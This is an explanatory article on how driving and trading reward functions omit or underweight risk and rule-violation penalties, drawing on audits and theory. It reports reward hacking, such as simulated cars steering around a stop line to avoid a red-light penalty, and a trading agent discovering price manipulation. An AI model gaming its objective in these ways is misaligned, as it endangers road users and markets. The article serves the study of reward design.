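# Missing risk and rule-violation penalties in the reward functions of self-driving cars and trading systems

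## How a reward function works and how a term goes missing

Many automated driving and trading systems choose their actions using a formula that scores what happens. Engineers write the formula, and software looks for the behaviour with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, this formula is called the reward function. It counts only what the engineers include, such as metres travelled, seconds lost, profit or a penalty for a collision. If they leave out a danger, a financial risk or a breach of the law, the formula does not lower the score for it, so the search does nothing to avoid it. Researchers have documented such gaps in published driving rewards and in simulated markets. The same cause is harder to establish in real crashes and market disruptions, because several other faults produce outwardly similar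 behaviour.

### Reward, return and policy

A learning system works in short time steps, often a tenth of a second for a simulated car. At each step, it observes the situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, which can be negative. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, such as a drive or a trading day. The system's policy determines how it chooses an action in each situation.

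Traffic and prices are partly random, so one policy earns different returns on different runs. Learning algorithms therefore compare policies by their average, the expected return:

J(policy) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁ to r_T are the rewards at each step, and E is the average over all the ways a run might go. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that J only ranks policies. The algorithm treats the policy with the higher J as better, so even a perfect algorithm can only be as good as that ranking. Because J is an average, a rare disaster contributes only its penalty multiplied by its probability, and that product can be very small.

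Driving rewards are typically a weighted sum of several terms, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Each term measures something different, and the weights set how the terms trade off against each other. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and describes rewards that balance safety, comfort and efficiency. Such a sum is called a proxy reward, and it is what the system actually maximises. It stands in for the true reward, which nobody has been able to write down because it would have to measure everything the designers and the people around the car care about.

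Systems that don't learn can have the same structure. A conventional motion planner picks the path with the lowest cost, and a cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed. In trading, the nearest equivalent is the target of an execution algorithm, a program that carries out a large order in pieces once someone has decided to trade. It might split a $100 million "parent" order into a hundred "child" orders of $1 million each. The Bank for International Settlements' *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020) describes a three-way trade-off in every such program between moving the price as little as possible, limiting exposure to price changes while the order is unfinished, and making sure the order gets done. Whoever sets the target makes that trade-off, perhaps without noticing. On May 6, 2010, the day of the "flash crash" in US markets, a large investor's program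 was selling stock-index futures with a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. The target gave no weight to price, even a falling one. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported from the regulators' findings that the program sent more sell orders when volume rose.

### A car at a red light

Suppose a car's reward function subtracts 0.01 for each second of delay and 50 for a collision, and has no other terms. The car reaches a light that will stay red for another 30 seconds. If it waits, it loses 30 × 0.01 = 0.30. If it drives through, it loses no time but has a one-in-a-thousand risk of a collision, so its expected loss is 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05. The policy with the highest expected return therefore runs every red light like this one.

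A designer can change the answer by adding a penalty for the violation itself that exceeds 0.25, the existing difference in penalty between the two options. Raising the collision penalty above 300 also works, because 300 ÷ 1,000 equals the 0.30 penalty for waiting.

The collision penalty affects the car's choice only through the chance of a crash. At an empty junction at night, where that chance might be one in 100,000, the penalty would have to exceed 30,000 to keep the car waiting. The violation penalty applies whether or not anyone is near, as traffic law does.

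But the 0.25 threshold applies only to a 30-second light. If the light stays red for 60 seconds, the penalty for waiting is 0.60 and the violation penalty has to exceed 0.55. A designer who picked 0.30 and tested the car on short lights would see it stop, but it would run any light that required a wait of more than 35 seconds. The car would not be malfunctioning, because it would detect the light, estimate the risk correctly and maximise exactly the score its designers wrote.

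### Four ways a term goes missing

An outcome can fail to affect the system's decisions even if the designers thought of it. The reward function may have no term for it, or the term may have too small a weight or a trigger too narrow to catch the bad behaviour. The run may also end before the harm occurs.

Stop signs are a clear example of a missing term. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies by self-play, in which copies of the learning policy drive all the moving vehicles in the simulation. Their map of Tartu, Estonia, did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Because yield signs are much more common there, the team treated every such line as a yield line and gave no penalty for crossing it. They then tested the policies in CARLA, where stop signs do count, and violations were common. The team watched recordings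 of 117 violations. In 62% of them, there was no other vehicle the car needed to respond to. In 24%, the car stopped for someone but not at the sign, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The team offers the missing reward term as a hypothesis, and the pattern fits it well. Training penalized collisions but not running stop signs, and the car usually yielded when there was somebody to hit.

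For trading, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, built a simulated market and an agent whose only goal was cash flow. The agent had to begin and end with no holdings, so it could not profit simply by owning something that went up. In this market, the effect of a trade on the price grows more slowly than the size of the trade. Buying in many small steps therefore raises the price more than selling the same amount in a few large steps lowers it, so a trader can make money just by moving the price. At intermediate volatility, the agent discovered profitable manipulation without any model of how prices react. At high volatility, neither the agent nor the other methods in the study did. The researchers deliberately left out market-abuse law to test whether the agent could discover manipulation, but a firm that rewards only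 profit also leaves it out, even without intending to.

A penalty with too small a weight is harder to spot than a missing one, because the term still appears in the formula. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's 2019 reward for city driving, which Knox and colleagues reproduce, has a collision penalty of 10. It also gives up to 5 for every tenth of a second on the road, with the maximum at 5 metres per second. The collision penalty therefore cancels only about 0.2 seconds of driving at the maximum reward. A collision also ends the run, so the car loses the reward it would have received afterwards. Most of the deterrent comes from this lost reward, which shrinks as the run approaches its 50-second limit.

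The trading reward in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) includes an explicit penalty for being invested during a crash. At each step the trader is out of the market, half invested or fully invested. It earns its share of the next price move, less trading costs, divided by recent volatility. While an indicator signals a crash, the reward also subtracts the trader's exposure multiplied by a weight λ. Ignoring trading costs, staying fully invested through a crash scores better than selling whenever the expected return divided by volatility is larger than λ. If λ were 0.1, for example, the trader would score better by staying in whenever the expected gain was more than a tenth of recent volatility.

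That formula's trigger can also be too narrow, because the extra penalty applies only while the crash indicator is on. If the indicator comes on late, a trader who built up a large position beforehand and held it through the first fall incurs the ordinary loss but no extra penalty for the risk.

In driving, a penalty is often triggered by a geometric test, and the details of that test determine which violations are penalised. Sisask and colleagues penalised a car for touching a stop line while the light was red, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. The policy sometimes steered into the oncoming lane, drove around the line and went through on red without a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 violations they inspected by hand. They call it reward hacking, which means earning a high proxy reward through behaviour that the true objective would rate badly. Most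 of the other violations occurred because CARLA also counts a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, and the training penalty did not. Another simulator, *TerraZero* (2026), checks the path swept by the car's whole footprint against a region around each stop line, and clears a stop sign only after the car has stayed below a set speed for a certain time.

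The last way a term can go missing depends on when the simulation stops. In a reward function that Wang and colleagues published in 2020, also in the appendix by Knox and colleagues, the penalty is 50 for a collision, 50 for running out of time and 10 for a red-light violation. Each of these events ends the run. A car that runs the light therefore loses 10, and the simulation stops before crossing traffic can hit it and trigger the collision penalty. The car also avoids the penalty for running out of time. If the light will stay red until time runs out, the car loses 50 by waiting and 10 by driving through.

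Designers can avoid this. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that runs a red light or hits something stops where it is, and the run continues. Sisask and colleagues end their runs after 20 to 40 seconds but add a learned estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Discounting, the common practice of shrinking later rewards by a fixed proportion per step, can cause a milder form of the problem. One 2018 driving system in the same appendix multiplied future rewards by 0.9 for each tenth of a second, which reduces a collision penalty of 100 to about 0.5 when the collision is five seconds away.

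The same cut-off can affect a market maker, a trader who continuously offers to buy and to sell. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026) uses realised gains as the reward, so a loss counts only once the agent has sold. If the agent buys 100 shares at 10 dollars and the run ends after the price falls to 8, the firm is down 200 dollars but the reward does not include that loss. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the broader point that rewards based on profit alone, with no term for the stock the agent holds, can produce ineffective and unstable agents.

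### Telling omission from other failures

A car that runs a red light may have a bad reward function, or it may have failed to detect the light. One way to tell is to ask whether running the light would still score higher if the system had the facts right and optimised perfectly. To check this, Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of the run that contains the bad behaviour, then the return of the same run changed as little as possible to remove it. If the bad run scores higher, the reward function is probably at fault. In the red-light example, the run with the violation scores −0.05 and the run without it scores −0.30.

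If the bad run scores lower, the system may simply have failed to learn. Sisask and colleagues tested policies that sometimes stopped halfway through a tight turn despite having room to finish it, and they suspect that such turns were too unlike anything in training. A new penalty would be a poor fix for that. Published papers often make it hard to tell a missing penalty from a failure to learn, because they report collision or success rates without the return.

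Software faults are a separate problem. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than 460 million dollars on August 1, 2012. The SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, found that a botched code deployment had activated a defective function in the firm's order router. The router then could not recognise when it had filled an order, and it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. No choice of reward weights would have prevented this, although limits outside the router might have.

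Sometimes designers consider a rule and choose to have the system break it. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a notice to the US road-safety regulator, describes a "rolling stop" feature that drove cars through all-way-stop junctions at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It operated only when seven conditions held, including good visibility and no relevant pedestrians or moving cars nearby. Tesla disabled the feature.

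These distinctions matter when reading an incident because each cause needs a different repair, and the wrong repair can make things worse. More training on a reward with a missing term tends to produce a policy that exploits the gap more reliably, and a larger penalty does not help a car that cannot detect the hazard. The cause also affects what an incident is evidence of, but official filings seldom establish which cause was responsible. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes its driverless cars' entry into closed freeway lanes to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first would resemble a badly weighted term, and the second is a perception error. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) is a little more specific. It describes how a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane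 and slow down without stopping, which means that at least the detection had worked.

Perception and valuation can be hard to tell apart. In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists a "low damage score" for the pole among the conditions for such a crash. The perception system assigned that score, though it sounds like a weight in a reward function. The map also lacked a hard road edge at that spot.

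A failure can have more than one cause. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to features that keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Those features had been in the software for some time, but the trouble began only when a new release changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour, and it started wrongly identifying the cars as being in the bus's way. Waymo's fix was to stop the software from ranking getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. If that fix had been in place from the start, the cars would probably have stayed stopped despite the prediction error.

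## What theory predicts when a term is left out

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, pointed out that a designer who leaves something out of an objective "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. Their example is a robot that earns a reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because they tend to disrupt the existing state of the environment, which may reflect what people want.

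The robot breaks the vase because going around it takes longer, not just because it is indifferent to the vase. Much of the later theory concerns when things the designer leaves out will get in the way of the task like this, and how much damage results.

### Attributes that share a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about, with higher always better. A robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. The important assumption is that all the attributes draw on a shared resource. A function C measures how much of the resource a state of the world uses. C rises whenever any attribute rises, and only states with C at or below zero are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

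Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the optimisation could not have settled.

A small example shows how leaving a term out of the reward can affect the true objective. Suppose a car has a speed score p and a safety score q, neither of which can go below zero, and that p² + q² can be at most 100. The true value to people is p + q, but the reward contains only p. The car starts cautiously at p = 2.8 and q = 9.6, for a true value of 12.4. As training pushes p up, the true value first rises, reaching 14.1 when both scores are about 7.1. Then it falls, and training ends at p = 10 and q = 0 with a true value of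 10. Raising p from 9.6 to 10 adds only 0.4 to the reward but lowers the safety score by 2.8.

The damage in this example is limited because safety can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. It assumes that, for any level of true value u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under that condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the true value down to u or lower, provided a missing attribute has a low enough floor. This holds for every u, so the loss has no limit. Without the condition, the loss isn't guaranteed for every incomplete proxy.

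The proof uses the same swap. It starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all possible states worth at least u. Lowering a missing attribute a little frees resources that can be used to raise the proxy score. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u, so it is worth less than u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy score will eventually pass the starting state's score, and every state it reaches from then on is worth less than u.

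Diminishing returns and some technical conditions are enough to meet the requirement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of resource spent on it. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, the robot ends up spending a lot on things people barely want more of.

The theory offers two remedies, which can be combined. The first is to make the robot hold every missing attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the designer has to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. If the robot may destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee. If it gives up a missing attribute only when the proxy benefits, people can make steady progress by always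 putting the currently most sensitive attributes in the proxy. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how often people step in. A car maker that updates its software after a small trial might manage this, but a trading program can do a lot of damage between risk committee meetings.

Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each interval, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps all the others unchanged. Under standard assumptions about the shapes of the value and resource functions, this method reaches the best possible state. However, it requires people to know the sensitivities, which are a large part of what they failed to write down.

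### Wrong weights

Listing every attribute may not be enough, because a proxy can respond to everything people care about and still be simpler than their true values. Neth, who also studies when maximising a proxy is harmful, objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit attributes entirely.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that rise with every attribute people value but may trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. The frontier is the set of states where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. If people would rate even one point on the frontier as terrible, there is a proxy of this kind whose optimisation leads to that point. In one example, the objective of a restaurant's software includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, but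 optimising it still eliminates satisfaction completely.

If the car's reward is p + 0.1q, training ends at a speed score (p) of about 9.95 and a safety score (q) of about 1.0, which is close to the result of leaving safety out. People would have chosen 7.1 for each.

Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but note that this doesn't make them likely. How likely they are depends on which proxies a training process tends to produce, which the model doesn't cover. A complete list of attributes still helps, because the system then at least reaches the frontier and doesn't sacrifice safety without gaining something in return.

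Adding terms can also introduce errors. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that receives even a small reward for a step on the way to its goal. In the paper's main example, the policy with the highest average reward stays at that step instead of going on to the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses a well-known case in which a boat-racing program circled endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards and didn't finish the race.

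### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, dropped the shared budget and asked a more general question. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, A and B, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

Moving from A to B then raises the proxy but lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true return.

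Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic, the proxy and the true reward are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, they are unhackable, at least when the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are safe if everything omitted matters less, in total, than any single thing included. Driving rewards will rarely meet this condition. The reward in the red-light example counted each second of delay, and almost any danger or offence matters more than one second.

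The safe case also disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing has a higher proxy return than one that always cleans the kitchen (0.5 against 0), but a lower true return (0.5 against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Randomising lets those frequencies change by tiny amounts in any direction, and when the two rewards weight them differently, some of these changes raise one return and lower the other. Considering only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

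So a simplified reward is almost never safe in this strict sense. Skalse and colleagues say the definition is arguably too strict, because it compares policies that training would never come across, such as one where a dishwashing robot happens to solve climate change. They stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They also show that useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do. This is a reason to restrict the policies the system may choose from, as well as to improve the reward.

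### Why expected profit contains no risk term

A trading system rewarded only for profit maximises expected profit, an average that doesn't measure how widely the possible gains and losses are spread. A certain gain of 1 dollar has the same expected profit as a coin flip that wins 1,000,002 dollars or loses 1,000,000. If the prize is one cent larger, the coin flip scores higher. A system that ranks choices this way is risk-neutral. Its reward subtracts every dollar lost, but has no separate penalty for a loss so large that the firm can't continue.

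Repeating a favourable bet makes the problem much worse. Suppose a trader starts with 1 dollar and can stake any fraction of it on an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time. Staking everything multiplies expected wealth by 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 each round, so after ten rounds expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 dollars. But a single loss leaves the trader with nothing. The whole average comes from the 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of winning all ten rounds and ending with 1,024 dollars.

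If a bet's expected profit is 20% of the stake, staking a fraction f of one's wealth multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f, so staking everything maximises expected wealth. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) concludes that a bettor who maximises expected wealth stakes as much as the rules allow whenever the odds are even slightly favourable, and is almost certain to be ruined over many rounds.

The usual alternative is the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and so the long-run growth rate. For this bet, the growth rate per round is

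g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

The slope is zero when 0.6 ÷ (1 + f) equals 0.4 ÷ (1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. The best stake for growth is therefore 20% of current wealth.

| Stake each round | Average wealth after ten rounds | Median wealth | Chance of ending with less than at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | 37% |
| 50% | 2.59 | 0.71 | 62% |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 99.4% |

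The average result improves down the table while the typical result gets worse. Above a stake of about 39%, the growth rate is negative, so a trader who keeps betting will almost certainly lose most of the money, even though each round is favourable on average. A logarithmic reward prevents this because the logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so no gain can make up for a chance of losing everything.

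Maximising growth is still only one attitude to risk. If the bet won 90% of the time, the Kelly stake would be 80%, so one loss would take 80% of the trader's money. Many firms would want to take less risk than that, and some trading reward functions subtract a separate penalty for risk.

People don't reliably supply the caution that a reward function leaves out. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) describes an experiment in which 61 finance students and young investment professionals bet on a coin that came up heads 60% of the time. Eighteen staked everything on a single flip, and only five had heard of the Kelly criterion.

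### When the predictions weaken

Sometimes an omitted attribute doesn't compete with the proxy for resources. Using the indicator takes almost no time, so a reward without a term for signalling gives a car no reason to stop signalling, or to start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's swap fails here because giving up the attribute frees no resources for the proxy. But traffic and market laws mostly forbid things people gain from doing. Waiting at a red light takes time, and a smaller position usually means a smaller expected profit. The omitted terms most likely to matter in driving and trading are therefore those that compete with the reward for resources.

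An omitted attribute can also improve along with the proxy. A car penalised only for delay will avoid most crashes, because crashes cause delay. But the link can hold for ordinary behaviour and fail for the behaviour found by optimising the reward. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach. Using bleach normally goes with cleaning, but the robot could also earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The self-play cars that yielded to traffic but ran stop signs at empty junctions fit this pattern.

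Weak optimisation can also hide the problem. Suppose a learner tests staking everything on the 60% bet in 100 runs of ten rounds each. There is a 55% chance that every run ends in ruin. In that case, the learner would record an average of zero and choose a smaller stake, which looks prudent. With 10,000 runs, about 60 would survive, the average would be near 6, and the learner would stake everything. More training therefore makes this learner worse. Simulations with stronger driving agents test whether the same happens in driving.

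Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, find that the information needed to specify a safe reward for a very capable system grows with how hard it is to single out a safe outcome and how many alternatives the designer must specify in case the first ones can't be reached. They argue that the amount is impractically large for complex environments. Their basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This seems too pessimistic for a car, since one penalty for hitting a person covers an enormous number of possible crashes. They extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the difficulty mostly remains, though their main example is software that runs an energy grid, where the possible failures are more varied than a car's.

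Their more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that if a system is kept close to a harmless baseline policy, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation will improve on that baseline, even if the proxy carries very little information. The car with the speed-only reward also improved on its starting point when its true value rose from 12.4 to 14.1. The theorem doesn't specify when to stop. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate the turning point in advance, so designers need a fixed limit on optimisation. Designers of cars and trading systems are in a somewhat better position, because they can measure collisions, violations and large losses during training even if the reward leaves them out, but this only works for omissions they have thought to measure.

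## Audits of published driving rewards and benchmark scores

Designers can also look for omissions before training by calculating the return that a reward function gives to a few chosen drives. Knox and colleagues did this for nine of the 19 papers they reviewed on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from venues that specialise in automated driving. They examined ten of the papers closely and relied largely on writing to the authors, because only one of the ten fully described its reward, discounting, time step and the events that end a run.

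"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" audits reward functions with eight checks. Five detect faults: hints added to the reward that may change which policy is best, rankings that contradict what people want, a tolerance for risk that people would not accept, loopholes a learner can exploit, and missing attributes. The other three only raise warnings: that two terms may measure the same outcome, that the designers may have tuned the reward by trial and error, or that the audited paper may describe the problem incompletely.

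### Reward shaping

Reward shaping is extra reward that guides learning rather than measuring a desired outcome. An untrained system rewarded only at the destination may never get there, leaving it with no reward to learn from. Designers therefore add signals such as a penalty for straying from the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers and arguable cases in two more.

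The hints in these reward functions mostly encourage good driving habits, but each is wrong in some situations. One paper's reward function penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Another paper's penalised having the turn signal on.

Some shaping is provably harmless. In the best-known method, the designer assigns a number Φ to every situation, such as closeness to the destination, and the bonus for each step is

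bonus = Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Over a whole run, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving the last Φ minus the first. If the designer gives every final situation the same Φ, all policies that start from the same place get the same total bonus, so the shaping cannot change their ranking. A lane-centre penalty does not cancel, because the car loses reward for every moment it is off-centre, even if it later returns.

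Knox and colleagues closely examined ten rewards, eight of which included shaping. None of the eight corresponding papers separated the shaping from the true reward or guaranteed that it was harmless, and only two acknowledged using it. One of those two, about a racing game, reported that the cars missed the best line through corners partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

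Shaping terms can also far outweigh safety penalties. A city-driving reward from 2020 subtracts 0.25 every tenth of a second while the car is one metre from its planned path, so a car that takes three seconds to pass a parked van at that distance loses 7.5. A collision subtracts 1. Nearly all of the deterrent against collisions comes from the reward the car loses when the run ends, which is up to 10 for every second of further driving.

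### A crash or a parked car

In the audit's best-known result, seven of nine reward functions gave a higher return to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would choose the parked car. Knox and colleagues audited ten reward functions but could not estimate both returns for the tenth, because a collision appeared to be impossible in its task.

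| Task and year | Parked | Crash halfway | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |
| Turning at an intersection, 2018 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| Original CARLA city task, 2017 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| City driving, 2018 | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Highway, 2019 | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| City driving with a motion planner, 2020 | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
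| End-to-end city driving, 2020 | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |

These returns come from the paper's appendix, with one correction. The appendix lists a crash return of −516 for the crowd task, which is the formula's result for a collision at zero speed. The corrected return of −2,342 uses the paper's stated assumption of 1.35 metres per second and reproduces the final result reported for that task.

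Knox and colleagues caution against judging the racing game by the standards of real roads. If the game is excluded, the count is six of eight.

The estimates ignore discounting and, for most of the city tasks, assume a one-kilometre route. A longer route makes crashing score better under any reward for distance, because the car collects more reward before it crashes. But the assumptions would have to be far off to change most of the results. In the original CARLA reward, each metre of progress adds 1 and a total wreck in the wrong lane subtracts about 2, so a car that crashes scores higher than a parked one after two metres at most. Nearly all of that penalty is for leaving the lane. The damage itself, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a weight of 0.00002. In the 2018 city task, a car that crashes at 60 km/h scores higher than a parked one after about 30 metres.

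All nine rewards give the highest return to a completed drive, so even under a reward that fails this check, a policy that can drive well has a reason to avoid crashing. The fault matters most when the car can't complete the drive safely, either because it isn't yet competent or because conditions are too bad. People would then want it to stop, but the faulty reward gives it a higher return for driving on until it hits something.

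### Indifference points

Even the two rewards that pass the crash-or-parked check may tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues calculate the indifference point, which is the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If a fraction p of drives succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway, the indifference point is where

return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

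Suppose staying parked returns 0, a successful drive returns 100 and a crash returns −50, and that the route is 10 km long and crashes happen at the halfway point. If p is the probability of a successful drive, driving and staying parked have the same expected return when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p is one third. On average, one of every three drives succeeds and two end in a crash, so the car covers 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km and crashes once every 10 km. Any policy that crashes less often than that scores better than leaving the car parked.

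Suppose the designer will accept at most one crash per 800,000 km. That is 80,000 route lengths, so the car must complete almost 80,000 drives for each crash. Each completed drive earns 100, so the return from a crash must be about −8 million. A designer who picks a round number that looks severe, such as −50 or −1,000, will make the penalty far too small.

When staying parked returns 0, the calculation reduces to

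km per crash = (crash penalty ÷ success reward + 0.5) × route length

Only the ratio of the two rewards matters, so doubling both changes nothing. A penalty for standing still lowers the safety standard further. In the intersection task, a parked car loses 1 by the end of the run, and driving and parking score equally at one crash per 0.11 km. Without this penalty, they would score equally at one crash per 0.26 km.

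The crowd task had the strictest indifference point of the nine, at one crash per 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate for drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37. A car at the crowd task's indifference point crashes about 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers. Under all nine rewards, then, a car could crash more often than a drunk driver of that age and still score better than a parked car.

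The comparison is rough because police never hear about many minor collisions, whereas a simulator can count every one, and because a kilometre through a crowd is much harder to drive than an average kilometre of road. Still, these differences would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 2,000.

Some researchers would object that a realistic penalty would prevent the car from learning at all. Early in training, the car crashes constantly. If each crash carries a penalty of 8 million, the best policy it can find is to stay parked, so it never gets the practice that would make it safer. On this view, lenient penalties are a training aid and don't indicate how much risk is acceptable.

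Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small crash penalty and gradually raise it to its full value. The low early penalty is then temporary shaping, which no longer affects the ranking of policies once the full penalty is in place. They also point out that no fixed lenient penalty would solve the problem raised in the objection, because the penalty that discourages crashes without stopping the car depends on how well the car currently drives, so it has to rise as the car improves. But the reward is supposed to define the task, which stays the same.

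This seems right in principle, but the audit does not test it experimentally, and Knox and colleagues list such a demonstration as future work. Training could also be difficult in practice. If the penalty for a crash is 8 million and a crash happens once in 80,000 drives, most batches of training data contain no crash, and the learner learns about little else from a batch that does. Starting with a competent policy has since become common, though, and several methods described below begin with one that has learned to imitate human drivers.

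### Loopholes and missing attributes

Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes, such as a progress reward that a car could collect repeatedly by driving in circles. They suspect the designers had already removed such loopholes through tuning, since all eight teams that described their process had used trial and error.

To check for missing attributes, "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" assumes that a complete driving reward covers progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car. All ten rewards it reviewed lacked at least one. The list is long and the paper describes the exercise as highly subjective, so this result is less damning than it may seem. Based on the paper's appendix, only two of the ten rewards respond to red lights, and both come from 2020 papers. Some of the other tasks,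 such as the highway and the race track, had no traffic lights, but three others took place in CARLA's simulated towns, which have them.

Checking for redundant terms matters because double counting hides an outcome's true weight in the reward. If a reward subtracts both a collision penalty and the repair bill, it counts damage to the car twice, and the designer may not notice that it counts injury to a pedestrian only once.

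### Rewards since the audit

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and found weaknesses in each. Twelve of the papers they cite use rewards that subtract a fixed amount for any collision. Such a reward penalizes scraping a bollard as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed, and doesn't penalize a near miss at all. Nine papers have no comfort term. Thirteen simply add the terms together, which gives safety no priority over progress.

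The traffic rules in these rewards mostly cover lane keeping and speed limits, with a few terms for following distance and right of way. None of the rules that the review lists covers traffic lights. None of the rewards strictly enforces the speed limit. They penalise speeding in proportion to the excess, so a large enough reward for progress can outweigh the penalty.

Abouelazm and colleagues also describe a car whose path is blocked by an object that will not move. If the reward subtracts points for each second of waiting, the total eventually exceeds the collision penalty, and the car scores better by driving into the object. The intersection reward in the table above has this problem, although it passed the crash-or-parked check. It subtracts 0.05 per second and 10 for a collision, so crashing scores better than waiting more than 200 seconds. Its training runs lasted at most 60 seconds,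 so the problem would not have appeared in training.

The review by Abouelazm and colleagues is only partly independent evidence, because it covers at least five of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues had examined closely. It is more informative about the field's methods. The reviewers found no framework for validating a driving reward other than the eight checks, and they consider some of those impractical to do by hand in complex traffic.

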